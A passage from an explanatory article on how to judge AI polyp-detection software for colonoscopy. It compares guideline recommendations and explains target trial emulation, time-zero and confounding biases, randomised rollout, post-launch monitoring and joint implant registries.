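Earlier modelling was much more optimistic. *Cost-effectiveness of artificial intelligence for screening colonoscopy*, published in 2022, estimated that AI would prevent 7,194 bowel cancers and 2,089 deaths a year in the US and save $57 per person screened.

### One model, several recommendations

In *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), the BMJ panel suggested that doctors not use the software routinely. The panel found the effect on cancer highly uncertain and expected little or no effect on deaths, but extra follow-up colonoscopies for many patients. It also considered patients' worries about anxiety and overdiagnosis. The recommendation is classed as weak, meaning that well-informed patients could reasonably choose differently.

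The European panel used the same evidence and voted 13 to 6 for a weak recommendation in favour, limited to screening and to checks on people who have had polyps. It gave more weight to the chance of avoiding a cancer than to the burden of follow-up. Bretthauer and colleagues acknowledge that no relevant studies of patients' preferences about this software were available, so both panels had to infer what patients would want. Asking patients whether they would accept 58 extra people in follow-up for an uncertain chance of preventing one cancer would cost far less than another trial, and would address the point on which the panels disagreed.

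The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) made no recommendation for or against computer-aided detection in *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (Sultan, 2025). In its own summary, AGA asks researchers to focus on outcomes such as cancers diagnosed after a colonoscopy, rather than on polyp counts.

In March 2026 NICE allowed the English health service to use six of these products for four years while the companies gather evidence. Its economic model estimated that every product with cost data was worth its price, but gave each only about a 50% chance of being cost-effective at NICE's usual threshold. The model used the adenoma detection rate in place of sensitivity, assumed that doctors would use AI only for the first colonoscopy and left out some costs of extra follow-up. Some committee members thought minor changes to the assumptions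 could reverse the result.

### Target trial emulation

Researchers can estimate benefit with a model that combines results from different studies. If health records cover patients whose care involved the tool, researchers can also compare them with patients whose care did not. In target trial emulation, which the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, researchers first write the protocol of the randomised trial they would like to run, then copy each part of it as closely as the records allow.

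| Part of the protocol | Ideal trial of polyp detection | Copy made from records |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults due for a colonoscopy who have never had bowel cancer | The same people, identified only from records made before the procedure |
| Time zero (the start of follow-up) | Day of randomisation | Day of the colonoscopy in both groups |
| Assignment | Chance | Whether the software was on, adjusted for everything recorded that affects both its use and the risk of cancer |
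| Follow-up | Ten years for everyone | The same period for both groups, allowing for people whose records stop early |

Getting time zero (the start of follow-up) wrong can make a useless tool look effective. Suppose 1,000 stroke patients leave hospital and 500 of them are due to get a brace chosen by software. The brace takes two months to arrive. In each group of 500, 50 patients die during those two months and another 45 die later, so 19% of each group die. An analyst starts follow-up at discharge but counts only those who received the brace as software patients. This moves the 50 who died waiting for it into the comparison group. The death rate then appears to be 10% (45 of 450) with the software and 26% (145 of 550) without it.

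A large American study shows how the other parts can go wrong. *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (GI & Hepatology News, 2026) describes how Muhammad Ali Butt and colleagues compared colonoscopies from 2015–2019, before AI was common, with those from 2022–2025. They matched more than 1.5 million patients in each period by age, illnesses and reason for the procedure. Interval cancers, diagnosed six to 36 months after the colonoscopy, fell from 0.21% to 0.11% of patients, a relative reduction of 47%.

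Butt's team did not present the study as an emulation, but comparing it with the protocol is still useful. The day of the colonoscopy is a sound time zero. The eligibility criteria are weaker, because the researchers excluded people diagnosed with cancer in the following 30 days, and trial investigators could not know at enrolment who those people would be.

Assignment is the most serious problem, because the study compared two periods rather than colonoscopies with and without AI. If AI assisted fewer than 47% of procedures in the later period, and those procedures were typical, it could not have caused a 47% fall even if it had prevented every interval cancer that would have followed them. Butt himself said that quality programmes and follow-up guidelines had changed at the same time, and that the data show "a temporal association, and not causation".

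The adenoma figures also suggest that something other than AI had changed. The share of patients with a recorded adenoma doubled from 1.8% to 3.6%, while the randomised trials found a rise of about a fifth, from 36.7% to 44.7%. The records evidently missed most adenomas, so better recording could explain much of the increase.

Shorter follow-up could account for much of the fall in cancers. A patient who had a colonoscopy in late 2025 had only a few months of records when the researchers presented their results in May 2026. If doctors did the later colonoscopies at a steady rate and the records ended at the end of 2025, those records would cover, on average, only 56% of the period in which an interval cancer could count. Unless the analysis corrected for this, recorded cancers would fall by about 44% even if the true rate had stayed the same.

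### Confounding by who gets the tool

A better study would compare colonoscopies done with and without AI in the same years and follow all patients for the same length of time. It could still mislead if better doctors are more likely to use the software. In an invented example, the software has no effect on cancer. Patients of the most skilled doctors have 20 later cancers per 10,000 colonoscopies and patients of other doctors have 50, a gap in line with the Dutch data. The most skilled doctors do 75% of the colonoscopies with AI and 25% of those without it. The study would then find 27.5 later cancers per 10,000 colonoscopies with AI and 42.5 without it.

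- With AI: 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 50 = 27.5 cancers per 10,000
- Without AI: 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 50 = 42.5 cancers per 10,000

The software appears to prevent 35% of cancers. Matching patients by age and illness would not make the comparison fairer, because the two groups already have similar patients but different doctors. Researchers could adjust for each doctor's detection rate from before the software was introduced, but this would not account for anything missing from the records, such as how carefully patients had emptied their bowels beforehand. They can also look for an effect the software could not have, such as fewer lung cancers. If they find one, the groups differ in some way the adjustment missed.

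Randomising a tool's rollout removes the bias that arises when hospitals choose whether to adopt it. The US Veterans Health Administration gave computer-aided detection devices for colonoscopy to randomly selected hospitals (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*). The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities with the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 without. The study's registration on MedPath excludes centres that acquired devices in any other way, which keeps enthusiastic early buyers out of the comparison.

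Earlier studies in routine practice had mostly found no benefit, so this study usefully supports the trials. It also shows that a health service can randomise a purchase it was going to make anyway and measure the result with its ordinary records. It does not settle the effect on cancer. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports that a large cluster randomised trial under way in Europe should provide evidence on cancer and deaths.

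### Monitoring after launch

Monitoring provides further results once a tool is in ordinary use. In its *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE makes the companies responsible for the data on polyp detection and will withdraw its guidance if they do not meet its conditions. NICE still prefers well-conducted randomised trials for measuring the software's effect.

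NICE's draft plan lists what to track: the number, type and size of polyps found, how many are removed, the laboratory results, how many people go on to regular follow-up, and how many later have bowel cancer. Cancer takes the longest to track. Clinical advisers suggested three years of follow-up, according to another part of the draft, which leaves companies about one of the four years to recruit patients. If post-colonoscopy cancers fell from 34 to 23 per 10,000 over ten years, as the microsimulation predicts, a study would need about 37,000 people in each group. It would need more with only three years of follow-up, so national databases are the realistic source of data.

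Detection rates can change even when the software works as well as before. Suppose half of 60-year-olds and a quarter of 45-year-olds have adenomas, and doctors find them in 80% of the patients who have them. A clinic that sees only 60-year-olds has a detection rate of 40%. If it starts inviting 45-year-olds and they become a quarter of its patients, the rate drops to 35%. Reporting the rate by age group would show that it was still 40% among 60-year-olds.

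Changes in treatment also distort the figures. The extra follow-up colonoscopies will find some cancers before they cause symptoms, so the number of cancers recorded in the first few years could rise even if the tool is helping. Effective treatment also makes a risk tool's predictions look wrong, as in the earlier preventive drug example.

Using the tool may also change how well doctors perform without it. NICE's experts cited studies from other countries in which detection fell below its original level after hospitals removed the software. If a doctor's detection rate was 40% before the software, 44% with it and 36% on days when it is off, comparing days with and without it gives a gain of eight points, when the true gain is four. To separate these effects, hospitals need to record performance before installation and preferably keep some sites without the tool for a while.

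### Joint implant registries

Registries for artificial joints are the best-established model of long-term monitoring, though the implants contain no AI. Sweden started one for knees in 1975, and the registry for England and Wales began collecting data in 2003. For each operation, the hospital records the patient and the exact implant. If the patient later has a repeat operation, the registry links it to the first, so it can compare that implant's failure rate with those of others used in the same years.

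Joint registries identified DePuy's metal-on-metal ASR hip implant by its high rate of repeat surgery. Australia's registry reported the problem before the registry for England and Wales did, and DePuy withdrew the implant in Australia in December 2009, eight months before the worldwide recall. By the time of the recall, surgeons had implanted about 93,000 of them. The registries limited the harm, but they could detect it only after patients had lived with the implants for years.

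Software would be harder to follow than an implant, which stays the same after surgery and whose repeat operations are hard to miss in hospital records. A registry of decision tools would need to record the software version, whether it was switched on and what the clinician did with its advice. For the brace program, it would also need patients' own reports of falls. Even for joints, repeat operations are an incomplete measure of outcome, since a patient who is in pain but too frail for more surgery counts as a success.

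### What each method can rule out

| Method | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Linked evidence | A benefit through treatment, if doctors' decisions stay the same | A weaker response to treatment among the patients whom only the new tool finds |
| Decision model | A large benefit, if even favourable assumptions produce a small one | An error in an assumption that every version of the model shares |
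| Target trial emulation | Distortion from mismatched starting dates or unequal follow-up | Unrecorded differences between the people who got the tool and those who did not |
| Monitoring and registries | A large excess of recorded harms compared with similar products | A missing benefit, where everyone has the tool and no comparison group remains |
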